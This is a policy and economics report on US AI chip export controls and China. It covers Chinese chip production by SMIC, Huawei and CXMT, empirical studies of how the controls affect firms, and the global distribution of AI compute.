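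Enforcement of the remote access rule will depend on BIS, which announced it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council (BIS 2026). ChinaTalk doubts that the Commerce Department, which includes BIS, will enforce it. Nvidia has promised to apply the rule worldwide and supports a law to authorise it, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*. Nvidia will also require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use software that checks where its chips are. So far the software covers just over 100,000 chips, a small fraction of those Nvidia has sold.

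## China's AI chip output under export controls

US export controls keep most Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's best chips and keep Chinese chip designers from using TSMC, so both groups have to turn to Chinese suppliers, much as they would if their own government had closed the market. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* reports that Jensen Huang of Nvidia argued along these lines when he lobbied for permission to sell the H200 in China. He had an obvious commercial interest, but his reasoning is the infant-industry argument, except that a foreign government provides the protection.

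### Guaranteed customers and missing machines

A captive market helps a foundry learn by making more chips, and it gives a chip designer customers who find faults in its software. Chinese AI companies had little reason to buy domestic chips or help improve their software while they could buy from Nvidia. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek once tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips with help from Huawei's engineers, but returned to Nvidia when it could not complete a training run. In April 2026 DeepSeek released V4, optimised for Ascend, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. By November it was reportedly training its next flagship model on Huawei chips, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*. DeepSeek would probably not have worked this much on Huawei's software if it could have bought enough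 Nvidia chips.

But a company protected by a tariff can still import its machines and components, while the US controls restrict those too. Suppose guaranteed orders let a foundry double its cumulative output twice. At a learning rate of 20%, its unit cost falls to 0.8², or 64%, of the original. If poorer equipment makes each working chip 56% more expensive, the two effects cancel out. Each further doubling then takes longer than the last, and the extra cost from poorer equipment remains until the foundry gets better machines.

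Higher component costs can also cancel the benefit of a captive market. Economists use "effective protection" to describe the net result, comparing what producers have left after paying for inputs with and without trade barriers. Suppose a Chinese AI chip would sell for 100 in an open market and contains memory worth 40, leaving 60 for everything else. If the controls raise the chip's price to 150 and double the memory's cost to 80, the chipmaker has 70 left and gains. If the memory's cost instead triples to 120, the chipmaker has only 30 left and is worse off than it would be competing with Nvidia.

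### Beijing's own measures

The Chinese government also protects and funds its chip industry. In May 2024 it set up the third phase of its national chip fund with 344 billion yuan (about $47.5 billion), roughly as much as the first two phases together. The fund buys shares in chip companies and their suppliers, so it pays for factories and machines but does not bring in orders.

Government purchasing rules create demand for Chinese AI chips. Reuters reported in November 2025 that regulators had told state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips and to remove foreign ones from projects less than 30% complete. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*, the government has since put domestic AI chips on its list of "secure and reliable" products for official buyers and drafted a $295 billion plan for a national network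 of data centres in which 80% of the chips would be Chinese.

Local governments also subsidise compute. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) describes vouchers that help AI companies pay for it, though these help Chinese chipmakers only if companies spend them on domestic chips. Some provinces also offer cheaper electricity to data centres that use domestic chips, which partly offsets the chips' higher power consumption. RAND thinks the government's support for AI will probably work overall, but that it allocates chips inefficiently.

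China protects its chipmakers most directly by blocking imports of Nvidia's H200, which US rules now allow. In July, Chinese officials told large technology companies that they could buy limited numbers for training models but should prefer Chinese processors for running them. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that the first deliveries reached ByteDance and Tencent in August, but that most of each company's allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland. By November, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

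Another 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, according to two unnamed sources in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. They would provide about two-thirds as much compute as Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in all of 2026. But the figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Even at $20,000 each, the chips would be worth $12 billion, while Nvidia reported only $2.4 billion in sales of licensed Hopper products, which include the H200, to Chinese customers in the quarter to 25 October. Unless Nvidia sold most of the chips earlier or had not yet counted them as sales, the estimate is too high. Nvidia said on 17 November that it had stopped shipping these products to China, but did not explain why.

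The prices that Chinese buyers pay for smuggled and resold chips give some idea of how strong the combined protection is. CNA's source says that a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China by the end of October, about three times as much as a year earlier. That is 750,000 yuan per chip, including a share of the server. Huawei's best processor, the Ascend 950DT, costs about 250,000 yuan and has roughly half the H200's arithmetic speed on paper, so it is now the cheaper way to buy arithmetic. At the H200's price a year earlier, it would have cost about twice as much as Nvidia's chip for the same speed. (A worldwide shortage of memory probably explains part of the increase.)

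### SMIC's advanced wafers

SMIC is the only Chinese foundry that mass-produces 7 nm-class logic, and estimates of its advanced capacity differ by a factor of about three. Nikkei puts China's output of 7 nm and 5 nm chips below 20,000 wafers a month, according to Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years*. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast 45,000 by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026, and called this conservative. UBS estimates 30,000–50,000 for all Chinese lines at 28 nm and below, which suggests Nikkei's figure is more accurate.

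Part of the disagreement may come from counting machines that do not yet work together. Zhao Haijun, SMIC's co-chief executive, told analysts that the company had bought some key equipment early but might not be able to use it in 2026 because it lacked the supporting machines. This is the clearest sign that the equipment controls limit SMIC's output even when it has customers. SMIC can still expand its older lines. Its total capacity grew from 1.02 million to 1.12 million eight-inch-equivalent wafers a month in the year to September 2026, according to *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026). The new total is equivalent to about 500,000 of the 12-inch wafers used for advanced chips, so advanced processes account for 4% to 12% of it.

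SMIC's newest process, N+3, uses no EUV machines and fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia is now adopting. Some reports describe N+3 as equivalent to 5 nm, but according to Lee (2026), in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*, a teardown of a Huawei phone processor placed the process in the 7 nm class and found a large gap in energy efficiency.

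SMIC does not publish its yields. Morgan Stanley estimated in 2025 that about 30% of SMIC's 7 nm chips worked, according to VnEconomy's *Trung Quốc sẽ tăng gấp 5 lần sản lượng chip tiên tiến*. Epoch AI assumes a yield of 70% for a 137 mm² phone processor. The two figures are compatible if they refer to dies of different sizes. Huawei's newest AI chips use 400 mm² dies, down from 665 mm² in the previous chip. If defects land at random, a process that yields 70% at 137 mm² yields about 35% at 400 mm² and 18% at 665 mm², which is probably why Huawei made the dies smaller.

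Even at such yields, Huawei's AI chips need few wafers. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make just over a million 950-series chips in 2026, each with two logic dies. A wafer fits about 140 of these dies, so at a 30% yield Huawei would need roughly 4,000 wafers a month. Phone processors would use more, about 10,000 wafers a month if Huawei makes 40 million a year, which is at least half of Nikkei's figure. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes 15 companies competing for SMIC's capacity. VnEconomy reports that the state will divide up the additional output, giving the most to Huawei and the next-largest share to Cambricon, the second-largest independent Chinese designer of AI chips.

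SMIC's finances have improved a great deal since early 2023, when it used only 68% of its capacity. In the second quarter of 2026 it used 94%, and its revenue passed $3 billion for the first time, up 36% from a year earlier. Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* attributes most of this to the export controls, which left SMIC's customers with no alternative supplier. SMIC has used this position to raise prices, as theory predicts for a sheltered foundry with no domestic rival. Revenue rose again in the third quarter to $3.19 billion, 91% of it from China, according to Ma's (2026) *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*.

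However, Zhao said SMIC's second-quarter growth came mostly from parts such as power-management chips, not from AI processors. Foundries everywhere were also raising prices, including TSMC, which has no captive market. SMIC's gross margin was 25% in that quarter, compared with 68% at TSMC. SMIC's record revenue is therefore good evidence of strong demand, but it does little to show that the company has become much more efficient at making advanced chips.

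### Chinese lithography machines

The controls also give Chinese equipment makers new customers. When SMIC could buy the best ASML machine, it had no commercial reason to help a domestic supplier improve a worse one. In July 2026 a state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna, began mass-producing immersion DUV machines, according to The Standard's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools*. It planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, far fewer than ASML sells, and to deliver the first to SMIC, its smaller rival Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT. The Chinese machines still need testing and do not match ASML's, so for now they are more useful as insurance against a complete ban than as a way to expand chip output.

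EUV machines are much further off. Reuters reported in December 2025 that China had built a prototype that was still years from production. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* described a 15-watt light source from the Chinese company Langdao Silex. ASML's early demonstration machines had about 10 watts in 2007, and even a later generation's 125–150 watts was too little for mass production. Langdao seems to measure the light where it originates, before mirrors absorb much of it, so its source is probably weaker than the comparison suggests. The company expects to need three to five more years to commercialise the source.

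### How many AI chips Huawei makes

Estimates of Huawei's 2025 output range from 200,000 AI chips to more than 800,000. The US Commerce Department gave the lowest estimate in June 2025. Other public estimates at the time reached 400,000, and McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, used 800,000 as a deliberately aggressive assumption. Later figures are close to that assumption. Epoch AI estimates 800,000, and the Chinese news site Guancha reported shipments of 812,000.

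The lower estimates were wrong partly because Huawei had larger stocks of foreign parts than most people assumed. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's main AI chip in 2025, found TSMC logic dies and South Korean memory. McGuire estimates that TSMC made nearly three million Ascend dies. Chinese companies also stockpiled about 13 million stacks of HBM before the US ban of December 2024. Much of the increase in 2025 is therefore weak evidence that Chinese factories had improved.

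For 2026 Epoch AI expects 1.5 million chips, the same number that the Wall Street Journal reported as Huawei's own plan. It breaks them down by the source of their memory:

| Chip | Memory | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower Chinese memory, probably not HBM | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

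Unit counts are misleading because the chips differ so much. Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's arithmetic speed by that of Nvidia's H100. An Ascend 950 counts as about 0.5 H100s, and the older 910C as about 0.8. Huawei's 1.5 million chips equal 880,000 H100s, with over two-fifths of that coming from chips with foreign memory. Nvidia's expected 5.9 million chips equal 23 million H100s. Huawei therefore makes a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, but they provide less than 4% as much compute. The chips with Chinese HBM provide about 0.5% of Nvidia's total compute.

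The newer Ascend chips are slower than the 910C on this measure because Huawei had to move from TSMC's dies to smaller ones that SMIC could make. McGuire pointed to this decline in Huawei's published plans and suggested that SMIC might have made few or none of the earlier chips. Arithmetic speed does not reflect that the 950 series is easier to program and can calculate with less precise numbers, which speeds up many tasks. Huawei's current system also connects 384 chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's. The larger number helps with some work but makes performance depend more on software.

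*China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that Huawei has brought its next chip, the 960DT, forward by three quarters to early 2027. Huawei has also begun stacking two layers of logic in its phone processors, a technique it calls LogicFolding, and says the first such chip is 54% denser than its predecessor. Export controls do not cover most of the machines that bond the layers. LogicFolding is a real innovation, encouraged by SMIC's lack of EUV machines, but Huawei does not plan to use it in AI chips before 2030.

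Other Chinese designers are growing quickly from a small base. Cambricon's revenue doubled to 6 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, and its profit rose to 2.3 billion. According to Wallstreetcn's *华为、寒武纪等被曝对AI芯片涨价*, a Chinese broker says Cambricon has been mass-producing the 690, a new chip with 196 GB of HBM, since early 2026. Reuters reported in September that Cambricon had not yet launched the chip. If the broker is right, Cambricon must have found a large supply of memory that Chinese companies were not known to make.

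### Who supplies the Chinese market

Every estimate shows foreign companies losing ground in China, but the estimates count different things. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, reports a forecast that the market researcher TrendForce made in June, and Tom's Hardware reports the others:

| Source | What it counts | Foreign share, 2025 | Foreign share, 2026 |
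|---|---|---|---|
| TrendForce, June | AI servers | 34% | 21% |
| TrendForce, August | AI chips | – | About 10% |
| Bernstein, an investment firm | Nvidia's AI chips only | 40% | 8% |
| Guancha | AI chips shipped by Nvidia and AMD | 59% | – |

Chinese companies can gain share of the country's AI chip market even as total sales fall. By Guancha's count, they shipped about 1.6 million of the 4 million AI chips sold in China in 2025. TrendForce expects shipments of high-end domestic chips to grow by 83% in 2026. If all domestic AI chip shipments grew at that rate, they would reach about 3 million. If those made up 90% of the market, total sales would be about 3.3 million chips, fewer than in 2025. This estimate is rough, because the two sources may define an AI chip differently.

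Counting units also understates Huawei's share of computing power in any year when Nvidia sold many H20s, because Huawei's 910C has about five times the arithmetic speed of an H20. None of these shares includes the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

The decline in imports may not last either. CNA reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, a weaker graphics card that complies with US export rules. If Nvidia delivers them and Beijing allows the imports, they will outnumber a year's production of Ascend chips. In a June Bloomberg Intelligence survey of 60 Chinese technology executives, companies planned to spend 46% of their AI chip budgets on local products over the next year, up from 30%. More than half would still go to foreign suppliers, despite the pressure to buy Chinese chips.

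### High-bandwidth memory as a test

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the best available test of whether a captive market is enough for a domestic industry to succeed. Chinese chipmakers cannot legally import HBM, and they pay several times the normal price for it on the grey market. A Chinese producer would have eager customers and no legal competition. CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, is the obvious candidate because it has the money and long experience with the memory dies that go into HBM.

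Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* reports that CXMT made a profit of 132 billion yuan ($19.6 billion) in the first nine months of 2026, after a loss of 5 billion yuan in the same period of 2025. CXMT runs three factories that can each process about 100,000 wafers a month, and it is building more. All of this business is in ordinary memory, where export controls don't protect it from foreign competitors. Samsung and SK Hynix may sell ordinary DRAM in China and even make some of it there. CXMT benefited from a worldwide shortage and from having built its factories in time, with state backing that began years before the 2022 controls.

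No Chinese company was producing high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in volume by November 2026. CXMT had planned to introduce HBM3 in the first half of the year, but in April it was still only doing trial runs, according to Telepolis' *Chiny bawią się w obiecanki cacanki. Realnego postępu brak*. It has since sent samples of the more advanced HBM3E to several chip designers and aims for limited production by the end of the year. Only 20–30% of its HBM3E stacks work, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, so it has to start two to four times as many stacks as SK Hynix for each good one. In tests, the samples performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation.

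This casts doubt on part of Epoch AI's forecast, which includes 240,000 Ascend 950DTs with Chinese HBM. These chips would need four stacks each, or 960,000 in total, within months of the start of production. Either the forecast is too high or Huawei has a source of HBM that outsiders haven't identified.

Huawei's own memory designs do not help much without a factory that can stack the memory reliably. The company says that both versions of the 950 use HBM of its own design but does not say who makes it. Epoch AI doubts that the 950PR's memory is HBM, because in a purported photograph of the chip the memory is too far from the processor. According to UA.News' *Huawei plans to unveil AI memory with a 4,096-bit interface*, Huawei will present another design, with a connection twice as wide as the current industry standard, at a conference in San Francisco in February 2027. Sky News Arabia's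 *هواوي تكشف عن شريحة ذاكرة جديدة لمنافسة عمالقة الـ AI* notes that companies often present theoretical designs at such conferences.

The shortage became visible in prices in the autumn of 2026. Mint's *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* reports these changes for Huawei's products, in yuan:

| Product | Earlier price | Price in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
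| Ascend 950DT | 20–50% more in September than two months before | Over 250,000 |
| Ascend 950PR | About 60,000 in January | Over 80,000 |
| Ascend 910C | About 90,000 in January | Over 110,000 |

Cambricon raised the planned price of its 690 by 20–30%, and smaller rivals made similar increases. Epoch AI had assumed that Huawei's 950DT would cost $20,000, half as much as Nvidia's B300, and calculated that the B300 offered 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar. If the 950DT costs 250,000 yuan, or about $37,000, the B300 offers more than six times as much. Chinese companies pay Huawei's price because they cannot legally buy a B300 at its normal price.

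Chipmakers may still be learning to cut production costs while prices rise, because a shortage can push prices up even as costs fall. But higher prices mean that Chinese AI developers pay for the protection by getting less compute for their money, and part of what they spend goes to smugglers and foreign memory makers instead of Chinese factories.

China's experience with HBM shows at most that guaranteed demand does not produce results quickly when the process is new and some of the equipment is missing. It does not refute the infant-industry argument, because two years is a short time to learn such a difficult process. CXMT may also have had more profitable uses for its wafers. Its gross margin on its main business was 85% in the first half of 2026, so every wafer it moved to HBM meant giving up a large and certain profit. Still, the low yields suggest that the technology is a serious obstacle.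 CXMT can import many of the machines it needs for stacking, but export controls cover those that fill the vertical connections through the memory dies with copper.

### What would have happened without the controls

Chinese chipmaking was already improving before October 2022. That summer, the analysis firm TechInsights found a 7 nm-class SMIC chip in a Bitcoin-mining machine. SMIC had therefore reached this level without the captive market that the later rules created, though it had already lost access to EUV machines. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* finds that the best Chinese AI chips went from about a tenth of the speed of the best Western ones in 2018 to about a third with Huawei's 910C. Huawei got that far with dies from TSMC. After it had to rely on SMIC, its newest chips fell further behind.

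Without the controls, Huawei would probably have better chips today, because it could openly use TSMC's latest process and South Korean memory. But it would also compete with Nvidia's best products in China, so it might sell fewer chips. SMIC would have lost most of its advanced orders to TSMC but could have bought the machines it lacks. This is consistent with RAND's judgement that the controls delayed China's mass production of AI chips by years while strengthening parts of its chip industry. The strengthening is clearest in the work on domestic lithography machines and on Huawei's software, which had few willing users before.

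McGuire regards Huawei's small output as evidence that the export controls work, while analysts quoted by The Straits Times expect the controls to speed up the switch to domestic chips. These views are less opposed than they seem, because McGuire compares Huawei's compute with Nvidia's, while the analysts are talking about the share of domestic chips within China. The controls can reduce Huawei's compute relative to Nvidia's and still increase the share of domestic chips in China.

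It is also increasingly unclear whether US export controls or Beijing's own import restrictions are protecting Chinese chipmakers from foreign competition. When the United States allowed H200 sales to China in January 2026, the chipmakers could have lost much of their protection, but Beijing kept most of the chips out. McGuire had argued in December 2025 that Beijing's earlier refusal of the weaker H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to obtain better chips. That has become harder to believe now that Beijing has restricted the better chips too. The Chinese government might have protected its chipmakers this way even if the United States had never imposed controls, but being cut off gave it a much stronger reason to do so.

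## Statistical studies of what export controls do to firms

Statistical studies estimate what would have happened without export controls by comparing affected companies with similar unaffected ones. Most use one of two designs.

An event study measures how share prices change around an announcement. After BIS announced its chip controls in October 2022, chip companies worldwide lost $240 billion in market value, and TSMC's shares fell by about 8%, according to Philstar's *Asian chipmakers plunge after US unveils China export controls* (2022). But chip shares were already falling, as Carpenter (2022) noted in *Chip companies are already slumping*, so part of the loss might have happened anyway. Researchers therefore first estimate how a company's shares usually move with the market. Suppose a supplier's shares usually move 1.2% when the market moves 1%. If the market falls 2% after an announcement,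 the shares should fall 2.4%. If the shares fall 5% instead, the "abnormal" return is −2.6%. Researchers average this figure over many announcements so that unrelated news about individual companies cancels out.

A difference-in-differences study compares how two groups change over time. Suppose companies that lost a Chinese customer raised their revenue from 100 to 105, while similar companies that lost none went from 100 to 115. The estimated effect of the export controls is −10. This estimate assumes that the first group's revenue would also have reached 115 without the controls. Researchers check whether the two groups moved together before the controls. If they did, the assumption is more plausible but not proven.

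### American suppliers that lost Chinese customers

*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) uses both designs to study US companies whose Chinese customers BIS put on the Entity List or one of two similar lists. Its share price data cover 156 suppliers and 250 announcements between 2010 and 2022. In the 20 days after an announcement, a supplier's shares fell by an average of 2.5% more than expected. This implies a loss of $857 million for the average supplier and $130 billion in total. The dollar figures seem to come from applying the average percentage fall to the average company's value, so they would be too high if the largest companies' shares fell by a smaller percentage.

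Crosignani and colleagues compare the suppliers with other exporters to China of similar size in the same industry. The affected suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6% and their employment by 6.6%, while their investment did not change significantly. Banks gave them smaller term loans, at higher interest rates and for shorter periods.

In the three years after a listing, the suppliers gained, on average, no customers in the United States or allied countries to replace those they had lost. They also ended 50–75% more of their relationships with unlisted Chinese companies than they otherwise would have, perhaps because they feared these customers would pass the goods on. The data show who trades with whom but not how much, so some suppliers may have sold more to their existing customers. The fall in revenue suggests that any such increase did not make up for the loss.

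Crosignani and colleagues left out 17 suppliers whose shares reacted more to a later listing than to the first. The first listing hardly affected most of these companies, so leaving them out probably makes the revenue and employment estimates larger. The researchers report that including them gives similar but less precise results.

This research covers listings in all sectors, nearly all of them made before October 2022, although CSIS's *Collateral Damage* presents it as the one prominent study of how the controls affected the US chip industry.

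CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* compares 30 large chip companies. Those affected by the October 2022 controls spent 68% more on research in the following two years than in the previous two, while the others spent 27% more. But the controls applied to AI chips and the machines that make them, so the affected companies also gained most from the AI boom. CSIS offers this as one explanation for the difference and government subsidies as another. The comparison shows that the controls did not stop the affected companies from expanding their research, but it does not show whether they would have expanded it more without the controls.

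Controls on exports to countries other than China can also cause wider losses. *CTRL+EXP+DEL* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, studies American restrictions on exports to Russia in 2014. Affected companies also exported less of their other products and less to other countries, and their average payroll fell.

### Who sold to China instead

In *Throwing sand in the chips*, Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026) study monthly exports of 32 categories of chips, machines and materials from 2017 to August 2024. They estimate that the controls reduced US chip exports to China by 21% but had no significant effect on US exports of chipmaking equipment. Equipment exports from other chipmaking economies rose by 66%, or about $11 billion a year. The increase was 139% for the European Union and 65% for Japan, while Taiwan's exports fell.

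Chinese chipmakers probably replaced some American machines with European and Japanese ones. But US equipment exports did not fall significantly, so this cannot explain the whole increase. Chinese companies may also have been buying machines before the Dutch and Japanese governments restricted their export, or expanding their factories under existing state plans.

The chip figure is a poor measure of China's access to AI chips. Nvidia's processors come largely from Taiwan, so they can reach China without appearing in US export data, and customs categories do not separate them from ordinary processors. In an earlier study using trade data for 2017–2021, Fukao, Hayakawa and colleagues found no evidence of the effect they had expected from US controls.

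### Losses at restricted Chinese companies

Chinese companies on the Entity List seem to have lost much more than their American suppliers. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, estimate that a listing reduced a company's revenue by an average of 58%, its employment by 33% and its total assets by 36%. They find no significant effect on profit or solvency. The first two estimates imply that revenue per worker fell by more than a third. The companies may have become less productive, or they may have kept workers they expected to need later.

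Only 149 of the 1,227 Chinese companies on the list had published enough data for the study, which required at least three years of accounts after the listing. The study therefore omits companies that closed soon after BIS listed them and any that did well but stopped publishing their accounts.

Crosignani and colleagues find that listed companies replaced many of their American suppliers with Chinese ones, and that their total number of suppliers did not change significantly. The number of suppliers does not measure their quality, though, since a foundry that replaces an American machine with a worse Chinese one still has as many suppliers. Investors expected Chinese suppliers to benefit. According to *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect*, shares of listed companies' Chinese suppliers had an abnormal return of 3.5%, while those of their American suppliers fell by 2.9%.

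### Research spending and patents

Findings differ on whether export controls make Chinese companies innovate more. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines a 2007 US rule on goods with both civilian and military uses. The other main studies examine the Entity List: *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China*, which covers publicly traded companies; Hayakawa and Yang's *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (2025); and a World Bank paper, *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024).

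| Study | Restriction | Research spending | Patent applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 2007 rule | +49% | +41% |
| *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* | Entity List, data for 2017–22 | Increase | Increase |
| Hayakawa and Yang | Entity List, data for 2015–22 | No increase | – |
| Cao and colleagues | Entity List, companies added in 2013–19 | – | −10% |

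Liu and colleagues have an unusually good comparison group. BIS had proposed to control 77 categories of goods but dropped 18 after a review, so the study compares Chinese importers of the 59 controlled categories with importers of the 18 dropped ones. The first group's imports of controlled goods fell by about 90% from the United States and by 55% from all countries, so other foreign suppliers did not make up for the loss. The increase in patents remains when Liu and colleagues match the companies more closely, but the increase in research spending is no longer statistically significant.

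Liu and colleagues also report that Chinese suppliers of the controlled goods more than quadrupled their patent applications in related technologies. The increase was from a very low base and amounts to about seven extra applications a year per 100 suppliers. They identified the suppliers from 2014 tax records, which date from after the study period, so the group may include companies that became suppliers because they had innovated.

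Cao and colleagues find that patent applications by listed companies fell by 9.9%, or by 14.0% after using later citations to adjust for quality. The whole decline came from companies that had previously worked with American inventors, and the other companies may have patented more.

The results may differ because losing an imported component gives a company a reason to develop a substitute, while losing American research partners makes it harder to develop one. The 2007 rule mainly affected imports, but the Entity List also disrupted research partnerships.

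The studies also count different types of patents. Liu and colleagues include utility models (patents for minor inventions), which Cao and colleagues leave out. This cannot explain the whole difference in results, because Liu and colleagues also find an increase in full invention patents that the Chinese patent office later granted.

Companies also choose where to file patents. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) finds that American applications for Chinese patents fell by 12–40% in restricted fields, and that Chinese companies filed less abroad. Companies that expect to sell less in a country have less reason to patent there, so their filings there can fall even if they invent as much as before. Cao and colleagues reduce this problem by counting each invention once, wherever the company first filed it.

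*How US Trade Sanctions Fueled China's Innovation Surge* (Blanding and Wen, 2026) presents the 2007 results as a warning about today's export controls. But the 2007 rule required a licence only when the exporter knew, or should have known, that the goods were for military use. Current controls also cover civilian uses of AI chips and many of the machines needed to make substitutes.

More patents would not necessarily lead to more chips. Huawei has designed its own high-bandwidth memory, but no Chinese company yet makes such memory in volume. Liu and colleagues do not determine whether the extra patents made companies more productive, and they find that the affected importers' sales fell by 3.4%.

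### Chinese AI developers since 2022

The October 2022 controls affected almost every Chinese AI developer at once, so researchers cannot compare restricted Chinese developers with unrestricted ones. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) compare Chinese developers with American ones. They count how often people "fork", or copy, software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub in the weeks around four US policy announcements (three export controls and the CHIPS Act). For projects related to language models, Chinese forks rose by 0.143 per project per week and American forks by 0.012, a difference of one extra copy of each project about every eight weeks.

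Even this small difference is uncertain, because Jin and colleagues infer each fork's country from the time of day, assigning forks made before 18:00 to China and the rest to the United States. GitHub records times in UTC, so unless the researchers converted the times, the "Chinese" forks include those made during Europe's working day and the American morning.

Jin and colleagues also find that China's output of papers on saving compute has grown relative to that of the United States since the 2022 controls. They compare the number of these papers, not their share of each country's AI research. If China's AI researchers doubled their output in every field while Americans published as much as before, China's relative output of these papers would grow without any change in Chinese priorities.

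DeepSeek is the usual example of a developer that the controls made more efficient. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a January 2025 Brookings article arguing that the controls might be speeding up Chinese progress by forcing engineers to make better use of limited compute. DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on Nvidia's H800, and the chip's slower connections gave DeepSeek's engineers a reason to move less data between chips.

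Developers everywhere want to save compute, so DeepSeek might have found many of its savings without the export controls. Jin and colleagues cite an estimate that, across the whole industry, the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Because DeepSeek publishes its methods, American developers can also apply them to their larger stocks of chips.

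Chinese companies have also released many more open models, which anyone can download and run. Alibaba released more than 100 from a single family in 2024. The controls may have contributed, since a company without enough chips to serve its customers can let them run its models on their own hardware.

The timing alone does not show that the controls led firms to release open models. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks after the October 2022 controls, and companies around the world rushed to build language models. The Chinese government had already promoted open-source software in its 2021 five-year plan, and newcomers often give products away to win users from established rivals. Jin and colleagues describe the link between the controls and open models as an association.

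### Stockpiles, subsidies and rivals

Companies often act before controls take effect. BIS published a draft of the 2007 rule almost a year in advance, and Liu and colleagues find that imports of the affected goods rose slightly beforehand. Chinese companies stockpiled high-bandwidth memory before the December 2024 ban. Stockpiling raises imports before the controls and lets production continue afterwards, so researchers may overestimate the fall in imports and miss the later damage to production. If investors expect an announcement, share prices fall before it, and an event study misses part of the loss.

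Investors can also misjudge the effects of export controls. Shares of the Chinese toolmakers Naura and AMEC fell along with those of other chip companies in October 2022, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada. But CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* reports that Chinese toolmakers have since gained market share.

The Chinese government was also increasing its support for chipmakers during these years. If it would have spent the money anyway, studies that attribute companies' extra research to the controls overstate the controls' effect. If it spent the money because of the controls, then the controls did lead to the extra research, but Chinese taxpayers paid for it. *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect* finds that state-owned companies led the increase in innovation among Chinese suppliers, which is consistent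 with subsidies causing the increase. Liu and colleagues find that private companies led the response to the 2007 rule, but their sample contained few state-owned companies.

Difference-in-differences studies can overstate the harm to listed companies, because companies in the comparison group may gain from the controls. Suppose two Chinese companies each have sales of 100, and after BIS lists one of them, 20 of its sales move to the other. The listed company now sells 80 and its rival 120. The study would estimate a loss of 40, although the listed company lost only 20 and the two companies' combined sales did not change.

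The error is smaller when many rivals share the lost sales, and Albertson and colleagues compare about 140 listed companies with more than 2,000 others. But their design measures only differences between companies, so even a very large loss at the listed companies would not show that Chinese industry as a whole produced less.

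## Where the world's AI compute is and how countries without chipmakers get it

Export controls affect China most, but most other countries have very little AI compute. Researchers can measure a country's compute by where the chips are, who owns them or who uses them, and each method gives a different ranking. If an American company owns chips in Malaysia and rents them to a Chinese developer, the chips count as Malaysian by location, American by ownership and Chinese by use.

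### Counting by location, ownership and use

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* has the most recent count of AI compute by location, which combines customs records with estimates of domestic production. In October 2026 it put 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 in the United States, about 10% in China, including chips China made itself, and the remaining 18% in all other countries. The American share is rising. Banyan Hill's investment newsletter *America's Stunning AI Advantage* repeats Epoch AI's annual figures, which are 60–63% for 2022 to 2024, 72% for 2025 and 78% for the first half of 2026. China received 18% of the chips by number, but its share of compute was smaller because those chips were slower on average.

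Customs records show where chips arrive, but some are then shipped elsewhere. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with smuggling. It estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, so China's share of the world's AI compute is much less certain than the US share.

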